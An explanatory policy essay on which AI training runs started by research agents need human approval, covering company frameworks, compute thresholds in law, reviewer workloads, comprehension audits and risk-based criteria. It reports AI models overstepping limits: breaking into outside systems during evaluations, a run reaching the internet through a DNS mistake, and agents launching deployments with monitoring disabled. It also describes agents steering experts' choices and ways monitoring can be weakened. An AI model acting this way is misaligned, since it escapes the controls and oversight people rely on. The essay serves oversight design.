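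All three companies have since moved away from these numbers. In its second framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind instead said it intended to test its most powerful models regularly, and to test any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability over earlier ones. A chain of ordinary increases would be covered only by the regular tests.

OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework now applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This includes "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability", as well as agents used only internally that substantially advance what OpenAI's systems can do. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

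Two details weaken this for chains of small runs. One is the word "unexpectedly", since a team that plans ten fine-tunes to reach a certain level will not be surprised when it gets there. The other is an exemption in a footnote. If OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, a fine-tuned or distilled version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. Suppose OpenAI fine-tunes model A into B and then B into C. If it exempts B because A was below the threshold, and C because B was exempt, the exemption can extend along the whole chain. The footnote doesn't rule out this reading, but it doesn't require it either, because OpenAI never determined that B was below the threshold.

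OpenAI's switch to more frequent automated tests has the opposite effect. OpenAI explains in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it needs tests that can keep up with frequent improvements, and that experts check more deeply whether those tests still measure the right things. If a team runs the automated tests on every version and compares the scores with a fixed level, it doesn't need a baseline, because a chain of small gains eventually reaches that level just as a single large gain would. The tests only have to be cheap enough to repeat and hard enough that a dangerous model doesn't pass for a safe one.

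OpenAI's monitoring rules from August 2026 already use a fixed level of this kind. They require monitoring for all RL training, and all evaluations with tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rules cover any RL run that starts from such a model, whether it lasts an hour or several months. They don't cover an ordinary fine-tune or a merge unless the team then tests the result with tools. Which runs OpenAI's September guidelines on safety documentation cover depends on what makes an RL run "frontier". If the word describes the starting model, the guidelines apply to every RL run in a chain, but if it describes the size of the run, they may apply to none.

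### Anthropic's current baseline

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer sets a figure for accumulated gains, but it still calls for a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all the company's publicly deployed models. A report must also cover internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose risks from misalignment or automated R&D well beyond those of the models in an earlier report. This always includes any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

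Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. A system card, the safety document published with a new model, can count as such an analysis, so each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose Anthropic released a model every six weeks, each 1.5 times ahead of the last and each with its own system card. It might reasonably decide that no single step was significant. After four releases, or 24 weeks, the latest model would be about five times ahead of the starting model. The next Risk Report would be due by about then and would have to cover the latest model.

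So the schedule limits how far the baseline can drift in public models. Internal models are a harder case, because the 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis starts only when Anthropic determines that a model's risks are significantly greater. Weekly fine-tunes might each make an internal agent slightly better at research without any one of them leading to that determination. These rules also govern what the company assesses and publishes. They don't require anyone to approve the next fine-tune, although the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development plans when they review a Risk Report.

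Both companies also have thresholds based on the speed of progress, and small runs count towards these as much as large ones do. In a footnote, Anthropic gives an example where compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two years of normal progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. That would cross the automated R&D threshold if AI had plausibly contributed a substantial part of the increase and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

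One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement is a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, with that pace sustained for several months. Nobody can avoid this threshold by splitting up runs, because it measures how much the models improve over time. But it takes months to confirm, and by then the models that crossed it already exist. OpenAI describes this definition as a lagging indicator.

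### How do California and the EU count later training?

Legal thresholds are based on raw compute. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original run and any fine-tuning, RL or other material modification the developer later makes. A developer therefore has to add up the compute used across the whole chain. If a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then does RL runs of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the first four RL runs bring the total to exactly 10²⁶ and the fifth puts it above the threshold.

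SB 53 doesn't require a person to approve the fifth run, even if it crosses the line. The law is mainly about transparency. A frontier developer has to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and large developers also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law gives no figure for a substantial modification, so the baseline problem returns once a model is over the line. Ten small updates might each be too minor to count, even though the tenth version differs greatly from the first.

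The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's recitals also include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment in that total. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework relies on both this definition and California's.

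The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a separate rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another company fine-tunes it ten times, using 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each time. Each fine-tune uses only 5% of the original compute, but the total passes a third at the seventh, with 35%, and reaches 50% at the tenth. The rule therefore applies to this company only if the authorities treat the ten fine-tunes as one modification.

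The one-third rule does not apply when a company's agents fine-tune its own models. Under the guidelines, later training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the compute it uses counts toward that model's total. This makes little practical difference for a frontier company, because its main models are usually far above 10²⁵ FLOP before fine-tuning starts, and the Act has no higher compute threshold that would put them in a stricter class.

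Even a rule that adds up the compute from every run can miss a large gain if the runs use little enough of it. DeepSeek's whole R1 project took about 5% of the chip time of V3, so an outside company that did the same to V3 would have stayed far below a third. Distillation is even harder to catch by adding up compute. A teacher with 100 billion parameters could write 1,000 solutions of 5,000 tokens each with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what the *s1* fine-tune took. Including those FLOP changes the total very little, and the much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher counts toward a different model.

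## What happens if people must approve every run?

A company could avoid disputes about thresholds and baselines by requiring a person to approve every training run. Nobody could then escape review by splitting a large job into small ones, and a reviewer would look at each step in a chain of fine-tunes. Whether the rule would work depends on how many reviewers it needs and how well they can judge a request in the time they have.

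### Staff and waiting times

Suppose a company's agents request 1,000 runs a day, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to read each request, check the code and data, and decide. That is 500 hours of work a day. If each reviewer spends seven hours a day reviewing, the company needs 72 reviewers. Agents also work at weekends, so if the reviewers don't, the company needs 100 of them.

At $150 an hour, the reviews cost $75,000 a day, or about $27 million a year. A frontier company could afford this, since the single large run in the earlier example costs about $70 million. But a $75 review costs some 450 times as much as a very small run of five minutes on one chip, which costs about 17 cents. For the 1-billion-parameter run described at the start, which costs about $1,400, a review adds only about 5%.

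Waiting is a bigger problem than money. Agents send requests day and night, but suppose all the reviewers work the same seven hours. By the time they start, about 700 requests have built up, and the 72 reviewers need the whole working day to clear them because new ones keep arriving. Little's law, a standard result about queues, gives the average wait:

average wait = average number of requests waiting ÷ requests arriving per hour

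Over 24 hours, the queue averages 354 requests and 41.7 arrive each hour, so the average wait is 8.5 hours. Night shifts would remove most of this delay, but only if the company has enough reviewers in total.

If the number of runs doubles to 2,000 a day and the staff stays the same, the 72 reviewers can no longer keep up. They can handle 1,008 requests a day, so the backlog grows by 992 a day. After 20 days, nearly 20,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait almost 20 days for an answer.

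Delays are most harmful to a search like Karpathy's, in which each five-minute experiment builds on the result of the one before. Even if a reviewer worked only with this agent, each cycle would take 35 minutes, and the agent would stop when the reviewer went home. It would finish 12 runs a day instead of 288. At that rate, the 700 experiments that took about two days would take 58 working days.

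Training at a frontier company has already had to wait for human review. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had paused higher-risk RL environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which a model practises) for several weeks on unreleased models. Most RL had resumed by then, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review. Reviewing environments takes much less work than reviewing runs, because many runs can use the same environment.

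Reviewers can also clear a backlog by spending less time on each request. The same 72 people can approve 2,000 runs a day at 15 minutes each, or 10,000 at three minutes each. A manager who tracks only the length of the queue would not notice that reviews had become shorter.

### How much of the agents' work do people read?

Human attention is scarce at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so many are building tools that show them what the agents are doing instead. Pistillo and colleagues quote another finding from the same research, that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Requiring approval for every run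 would therefore add a human step when a company that wants faster research has a strong incentive to remove such steps.

People read very little of what the agents do. Drawing on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and a related publication, Pistillo and colleagues give these figures for the company's most-used internal platform:

| Stage | Transcripts per week |
|---|---|
| Agents produce | Roughly 50 to 100 million (estimated from the share flagged) |
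| AI monitors flag | About 100,000 |
| People read | About 50 |

People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and one in a million or fewer of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that its monitors escalated for review between 1 and 10 of every 100,000 records of internal coding agents.

These figures show how much work the companies' human reviewers handle at present. Anthropic's reviewers handle 50 transcripts a week, while the invented example has 7,000 requests a week. The figures cover agent activity in general, such as writing code or searching files, so they don't show how many requests to start a training run people read. Neither company has to approve this activity before it happens.

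Reading 50 transcripts could be enough if the automated filters reliably pick out the worst ones, but Anthropic hasn't established that they do. It says it did not extensively evaluate the AI summaries that reviewers rely on or the human review itself.

An automated filter can miss something important, as happened in one search at Anthropic. After its models broke into outside systems during hacking evaluations, Anthropic used an agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, including a fourth incident that Anthropic found in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Reading all 141,000 at five minutes each would have taken 72 people more than 23 working days.

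Human review can also be too slow to prevent harm. Anthropic's reviewers almost always read a flagged transcript within a week, but a short training run finishes long before the week is up. At OpenAI, a person began examining the DNS breach of 20 September within minutes, but Pistillo and colleagues note that the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run, enough time for 30 five-minute experiments.

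Public code shows that review can become less thorough while people keep approving changes. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined proposed code changes in open-source projects from 224 organisations working on AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the months up to June 2026. For changes with no detectable AI involvement, the share that a second person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%, but reviewers wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines. For changes with signs of AI use, the comment rate fell to 36% of its earlier level.

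Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate would have fallen to about 35%, so they may have spread the same attention over more code. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say. Review was rarest for 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. By the end, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, or about 40% in projects that stayed active throughout.

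### Who really makes the decision?

A person can have the right to decide while someone else makes the real choice. Pistillo and colleagues cite *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, for this point. When subordinates prepare the options and recommend one, the people in charge tend to approve it. This is often sensible, because a manager who knows less than a subordinate would be guessing if she chose something else.

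Suppose an agent considers 40 experiments and asks to run five. A human approver can refuse any of the five, but she never sees the other 35 and would need hours to work out whether one of them was better. If she has time to study only one request in ten and approves the rest, the agent in effect decides the other nine, even though she approved them.

Setting the research agenda and the budget may therefore give people less control than it seems, because agents can still write all the options. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents choose small experiments, cites an assessment in which METR saw no sign that any of four frontier companies had left the agenda or the budget to agents. *rTaste* also found that agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at coming up with them, so an approver in a hurry shouldn't rely on the agent's ranking.

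Anthropic has tested how strongly an agent can influence experts' research decisions. In October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial with 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. The analysts had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand a programme that advises farmers. Fifty of them worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

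The task involved four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. For example, an analyst could measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of cost. A secret coin toss determined which option each agent would favour, according to *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* on the Russian news site The Insider. The agent argued for that option but was not allowed to mislead the analyst, and it had to change its position if the evidence went against it.

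The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of these decisions. The right comparison is the coin toss, which would have produced agreement about half the time if the agents had had no influence. The 11 people who worked alone played no part in that comparison. To see how large the effect is, suppose the agent settled a share s of the decisions and the analysts made the rest independently, agreeing with the agent half the time by chance:

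s + (1 − s) ÷ 2 = 0.86

This gives s = 0.72, so on this simple model the agents settled nearly three-quarters of the choices.

Analysts who had already stated a preference were harder to influence. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. Because the coin toss made both situations equally likely, these analysts would have ended up with the agent's option about 77% of the time. Approvers might therefore keep more control if they wrote down their own view before reading the agent's. The evidence is only suggestive, because the analysts who stated a preference may have been more confident from the start.

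Many of the analysts did not seem to notice the agent's influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Among those who answered the final survey, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. So a company can't find out whether its approvers think independently just by asking them.

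The agents had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. With only 50 people, this difference could easily be due to chance. *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a report on the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, gives the researchers' explanation that the analysts had numerical results by then, and the task set a threshold of 3–4% for the productivity gain. Before an agent runs an experiment, a company could likewise set the score it must reach. That would help less if the agent also chose how to measure the score, and in the trial the agents had already influenced the methods that produced the numbers.

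The trial may overstate how much agents influence people in everyday work, because the researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences. It also covered only one task, as UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* points out. Because both options were always reasonable, following the agent was never a mistake, so the trial couldn't measure how often people would approve a bad proposal.

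Working with an agent may even have improved the analysis. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 without one. The median time to finish was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 minutes without. But the 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so the agents may not have caused these differences.

People also tend to stop approving individual steps as they get used to an agent. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. These figures come from coding sessions,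 and people who dislike the tool may stop using it before reaching 750 sessions. Still, they suggest that requiring approval for every run would go against the habits of the people who have to follow the rule.

Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". If the person approving a run also needs a model to explain the request, the approval depends on that model's description of the run.

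### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues consider approval meaningless if the people who approve AI-written work don't understand it. They propose comprehension audits, in which staff have to explain selected pieces of research to independent auditors. The procedure resembles the oral examination for a doctoral thesis:

1. The auditors choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment and its conclusions or a change to the training recipe. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, for instance very little human review.
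2. They study the code, data, results and records of decisions before they tell the staff about the audit.
3. They call the staff to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at short notice so that nobody has time to learn the answers. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.
4. They grade the staff's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
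5. After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use. Work resumes once the auditors have verified that the staff understand it.

For each important part of the design, the code and the research process, at least one person on the team has to be able to answer the auditors' questions. Nobody has to explain the trained model's behavior beyond what the field understands. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases.

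The number of audits doesn't have to grow with the number of runs, because a single contribution can cover hundreds of agent runs. If staff would fail a share f of all possible audits, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. This suits the audits' intended purpose, which is to detect a general loss of understanding. The audits offer less protection if one badly understood experiment could cause serious harm. If staff would fail on 100 out of 1,000 contributions, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, but on average they find only about two of the 100.

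An audit also can't prevent a run, because it examines work that staff have already accepted. A team can pass after making a bad decision, since the grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding. For example, a researcher who can explain in detail why she let an agent train on dangerous data has shown that she understood the experiment. The company would need another process to decide whether she should have allowed it.

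Audits may still change how people work between audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Audits will only have this effect if staff believe the auditors will report failures. An internal auditor may face pressure from management before a release, and an outside firm may depend on the company for access or income. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by outsiders whom the company can't choose itself.

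Nobody has tried comprehension audits at a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. The reviewers in the invented example use 1,000 hours every two days. The pilot would have no binding consequences. If the auditors found no gaps, this could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were too easy.

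### Testing approvers with flawed proposals

A company can also test its approvers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones they reject. Pistillo and colleagues suggest this for go/no-go decisions reserved for people, to find out whether they just approve whatever an agent recommends. The same test could apply to small runs. A test request might describe an ordinary comparison of two data mixtures while the attached code also turns off a monitor. The job scheduler would have to block that run even if the approver approved it.

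Other sectors already use test cases to check people's work. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and American clinical laboratories must process test samples without knowing the correct results in advance.

Testing reviewers with deliberately flawed requests also gives them practice. In the invented example, each reviewer handles 14 requests a day. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer will see one about every 700 working days, or roughly three years. Someone who has approved thousands of harmless requests in a row will probably not read the next one very carefully. If 50 flawed requests were added each day, each reviewer would see one every day or two, and the reviewers together would spend 25 more hours a day on review.

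The company also has to count how many sound proposals people reject, because an approver who refuses everything would catch every flawed one. If approvers catch 40 out of 50 flawed proposals, the measured rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how well people do in practice, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The tests also cover only flaws that someone thought to include, and a capable agent trying to mislead an approver might find others.

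Apollo Research has run similar tests on AI monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI. It inserted failures of varying severity into real records of agents' work and measured how many the monitors missed. No company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for them as future work. The closest test on research decisions is the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, in which the agents argued only for reasonable options. Repeating the trial with a serious flaw in one of the two options would show how often experts notice a problem that the agent doesn't mention.

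## Which runs still need a human decision?

If reviewers can examine only a small share of the runs that agents request, the company has to choose which ones they see. The usual way is by size, which works fairly well for pretraining, where more compute tends to produce a more capable model. But size measures what a run uses, while the purpose of a review is to prevent damage, especially damage that the company can't undo afterwards. A review is worth its cost if:

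chance of serious harm × lasting damage × chance that the reviewer catches the problem > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs $75 and reviewers catch 80% of flawed requests, as in the earlier examples. If a run could do $10 million of lasting damage, a review pays for itself when the chance of that damage is above about 1 in 107,000. A review never pays for itself when the run can waste at most $50 of chip time. Nobody knows these chances precisely, so the formula is better for ranking runs than for setting a cut-off.

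Ranking runs by compute can place a riskier run below a safer one. Suppose a team trains a 400-billion-parameter model by RL on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each task and 5,000 tokens per attempt. Generating and training on these 80 million tokens takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. One of the 1-billion-parameter runs described at the start takes four times as much. But the RL run gives a frontier-scale model 16,000 chances to do something nobody wants. If the model tries to leave its sandbox in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, there is an 80% chance that it tries at least once during the run.

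The July Hugging Face incident arose during an evaluation, not a large pretraining run. To find dangerous runs, a company therefore needs to look at compute and also at the starting checkpoint, the reward, the available tools, how the result will be used and any effect on monitoring.

### Capability of the starting checkpoint

A model starts a training run with the abilities it already has. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warns that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm through misaligned actions during internal development as well as after release. Even a very short run with such a model therefore exposes the company to that risk.

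This criterion also takes little work to apply, because one set of tests covers every run that starts from the same checkpoint. If agents launch 1,000 runs a day from ten checkpoints, the company only has to test those ten checkpoints.

Distillation is a borderline case because the starting checkpoint may be weak while the ability comes from a stronger model. The company could apply the criterion to the most capable model that contributes weights or training data. Companies use strong models to write data for all kinds of small ones, so this would include many harmless runs. A reviewer would therefore also need to know what the data trains the small model to do.

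### What the training rewards

An RL run that rewards successful break-ins deserves more attention than one that rewards accurate translations, even if both start from the same checkpoint and use the same compute, because RL makes the rewarded behaviour more common. Ordinary fine-tuning does the same for the behaviour shown in its examples.

OpenAI's August security rules required the strictest safeguards for work with Astra, work with models specialised in cybersecurity, and all other cyber-related jobs. A hacking experiment on a weaker model therefore gets the same protection as an experiment on Astra.

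A reward can also encourage a bad habit even when the subject is harmless. Suppose a run rewards agents for finishing office tasks within an hour. Agents that ask for permission before they delete or send anything finish 70% of the tasks in time, and agents that don't ask finish 80%. Training will push the model towards not asking, although nobody intended that. A reviewer who sees only the label "office tasks" would miss the problem, which is that the scoring code counts time spent waiting for an answer towards the hour.

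### Access to tools and networks

Deleting a model ends the harm if the model only wrote text during training and nothing acted on that text. But a model that can run code or reach the internet can change other people's systems, and deleting its weights won't repair them. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it restricted network and tool access for "higher-capability models and associated activities", with no exception for small jobs.

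A model's code can run on the company's machines even when the job description truthfully says that the model has no tools. In many programming runs, the model writes its solution as plain text and a separate program runs it to score it. OpenAI's August sandbox requirements cover such jobs, as well as software that could be compromised by processing a model's output.

A run's real access may also differ from what was permitted. The training run that reached the internet through a DNS mistake in September was supposed to be offline. A reviewer should therefore consider what the model could reach if one barrier failed, especially when the starting checkpoint is good at finding such failures.

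### Rules that combine capability and tools

OpenAI's monitoring rules changed in this direction during 2026. Until the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor all training and inference with tools. (Inference is the use of a model to produce output.) The August rules described earlier apply to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the size of the run. OpenAI extended them to all of Astra's inference with tools on 7 August, so they also cover an Astra agent that is only writing code for somebody else's experiment.

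OpenAI defined its September pause in similar terms. After stopping the run that had reached the internet, it paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pause therefore covered a five-minute RL run with tools on one of those models, but not a much larger ablation on a weak model.

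The wording leaves some doubt about whether "with tool-use" applies to training or only to inference. If it applies to training, an ordinary fine-tune without tools could have gone ahead. But according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), OpenAI later described the measure simply as a pause in training and testing its most capable models, which suggests that such a fine-tune had to stop too.

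OpenAI's Control Room requires every research job that uses a model as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case, which is closer to human approval than monitoring is. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, this rule covers RL experiments, evaluations and data processing. Each job gets an identification number, and whenever the job requests model output, the system that runs the models checks whether it still has permission. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. Several jobs could rely on the same safety case, so a person may never look at a particular job. The rule doesn't cover an ordinary pretraining ablation, because no model acts as an agent inside the run.

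### Whether anyone will use or build on the result

A model can pass on an unnoticed fault if employees use it or later runs start from it, but not if the company deletes it after the experiment. If agents start five new runs from each checkpoint they keep, and keep all five results, one checkpoint has 155 descendants after three generations. If the company then discovers a fault in the original, it has to test or discard all of them.

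Under this criterion, people can often wait to decide until the run is over and they can test the finished model. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before they can be used internally. Waiting doesn't help if the danger is that the model will break into something during training.

A model can affect later models even after the company deletes it. Suppose an agent trains a small model to remove low-quality documents from the training data, uses it once and deletes it. The filtering will still affect every later model trained on that data. A request to start a run should therefore state whether the company will keep weights, data, code or only a score. If an agent later wants to use a discarded experiment for something else, that needs a new decision.

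### Changes to monitoring or evaluation

Weakening a monitor can make every run it watches more dangerous. Suppose agents do 1,000 things in a year that a monitor ought to flag, and a fine-tune lowers the monitor's detection rate from 90% to 80%. The monitor then misses 200 of them instead of 100. Correct alerts fall from 900 to 800, so a manager who looks only at the alerts might conclude that the agents are behaving better.

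Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI incident report in which agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. They also note that Epoch AI's list of research decisions omits whether to relax agent monitoring. A company that used the list to decide what people must approve would leave out one of the most important decisions.

A run can weaken monitoring without changing the monitor. For example, a team might try to save compute by rewarding a model for reaching correct answers with less written reasoning. A monitor that reads this reasoning will then have less information. This may not matter with a weak model, but with a strong one a person should decide whether the saved compute justifies the weaker monitoring. The team can inform that decision by running a short trial and then checking whether the monitor still catches known kinds of misbehaviour.

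### Compute

A compute threshold is still useful for pretraining from random weights, because there is no starting model to test and the result may be more capable than any model the company has. The cost of a very large run is also reason enough for a review.

Outside reviewers still give much of their attention to the largest runs. METR will conduct separate assessments of alignment and monitoring at OpenAI, both focused on the company's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is a reasonable use of a small outside team, since the largest run is likely to produce one of the strongest models. But METR will learn less about thousands of short runs started from the same checkpoints, unless those runs share the large run's environment and monitoring.

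A restart after a hardware failure doesn't need a new human decision if the team continues from the last checkpoint with the same data and settings, even if the rest of the run is far above the compute threshold. It does need one if the team uses the interruption to change the reward or give the model new tools, because the earlier approval didn't cover those changes.

OpenAI has proposed a measure that could replace FLOP in some of these decisions. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human capabilities. Before crossing a limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The proposed measure is perplexity, together with other evaluations:

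perplexity = e^loss

The earlier forecast for a large run was a loss of 1.85, or a perplexity of 6.36. With the improved recipe, the loss was 1.83 and the perplexity was 6.23. Perplexity therefore reflects a better recipe, which a FLOP count doesn't, and a team can forecast perplexity before the run starts.

Perplexity is much less suitable for RL. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. A short RL run could make a model much better at hacking and hardly change its perplexity. A FLOP threshold also works worst for such runs. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models, which is closer to what an approver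 of such a run needs to know.

### Proposals for reserved decisions

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they will never leave to agents. Their examples include go/no-go decisions on costly pretraining runs, larger experiments, deployment and weaker oversight. Others are whether to use a checkpoint as the basis for further development, whether to approve, delay or pause development after a risk assessment, and whether to retire or replace a model. They suggest that policymakers could use these examples to develop a common taxonomy. They also want companies to describe any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for humans.

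Only the decisions on pretraining and larger experiments are mainly about starting runs. The checkpoint decision would affect small runs more, because a person would have to decide at each fine-tune in a series, however little compute it used.

Pistillo and colleagues also mention shutting down agents or training runs as a decision that could be reserved for people. If this meant that only a person could stop a run, the company would respond more slowly to an accident. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. A company could let software stop a run but require a person to restart it, because a mistaken restart can let a dangerous run continue, which is worse than the chip time usually lost to a mistaken stop.

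Oversight can also vary with the agent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Somebody who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues cite the paper for the point that an agent's autonomy helps determine how much oversight it needs. An ablation might then need no approval if the agent running it can edit only one file, but need a person's approval if the agent also controls the training data and the job scheduler.

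National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* also recommends more oversight for more autonomous systems. It suggests financial regulation as a model, since financial firms have long had to name supervisors for their automated systems. Naming a supervisor makes clear who is responsible, but a supervisor with thousands of runs still has to choose which to examine. Tying oversight to autonomy also requires the most human attention where a company gains most from leaving people out.

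Guidance from a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, ties the need for human approval to how risky an action is and how hard it is to reverse. The guidance also includes the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task requires. Limiting access can make approval unnecessary, because an agent that can't reach the main model's weights can't start a run on them.

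Whether a run needs a human decision can depend on which proposal is applied. Suppose an agent fine-tunes a model for an hour and plans to use the result as the new starting point for the team's experiments. Under the Apollo list, a person decides, because the agent is choosing a basis for further development. Under a rule based on autonomy, whether a person must decide depends on how freely the agent works. Under a rule based on risk and reversibility, the agent might go ahead without approval at first, since the old checkpoint still exists, but would need approval once many other runs depended on the new one.

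A fixed list is the easiest of these rules to audit, because an outsider can check whether a person made each listed decision. But it can miss new kinds of run. A rule based on risk can cover those, but someone has to estimate the risk each time. If the agent proposing the run makes that estimate, the rule depends on the judgement it was supposed to check.

Anthropic has not yet committed to any of these. In its amended share-offering filing of 2 November 2026, it said it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its AI R&D. Pistillo and colleagues found that it had not specified which decisions. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The company may therefore need to choose soon. Until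 it names the decisions, outsiders can't tell whether an agent has made one that required human approval.

### Four cases

The table applies the six criteria to four kinds of request. The entry for the monitoring model assumes a fine-tune of 8 billion parameters on 20 million tokens.

| | Five-minute ablation on a tiny model | Short RL run on the strongest internal model, with tools | Fine-tune of a monitoring model | Change to the main recipe |
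|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Random weights | The most capable available | A fairly small model | None, because no run takes place |
| Reward or examples | Predicting text | Completing tasks | Labelled examples of good and bad behaviour | May change the reward in later runs |
| Tools and networks | None | Runs code and may reach a network | None | None directly |
| Use of the result | A score and perhaps a code edit | A checkpoint that others may use | Watches other agents | Affects later models |
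| Monitoring or evaluation | No change | Possible indirect effect | Direct change | Depends on the change |
| Compute | About 10¹⁷ FLOP | About 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | About 10¹⁸ FLOP | Almost none |
| When a person should decide | No decision for the run | Before the start and before use | Before the new monitor replaces the old one | Before a main model uses the change |

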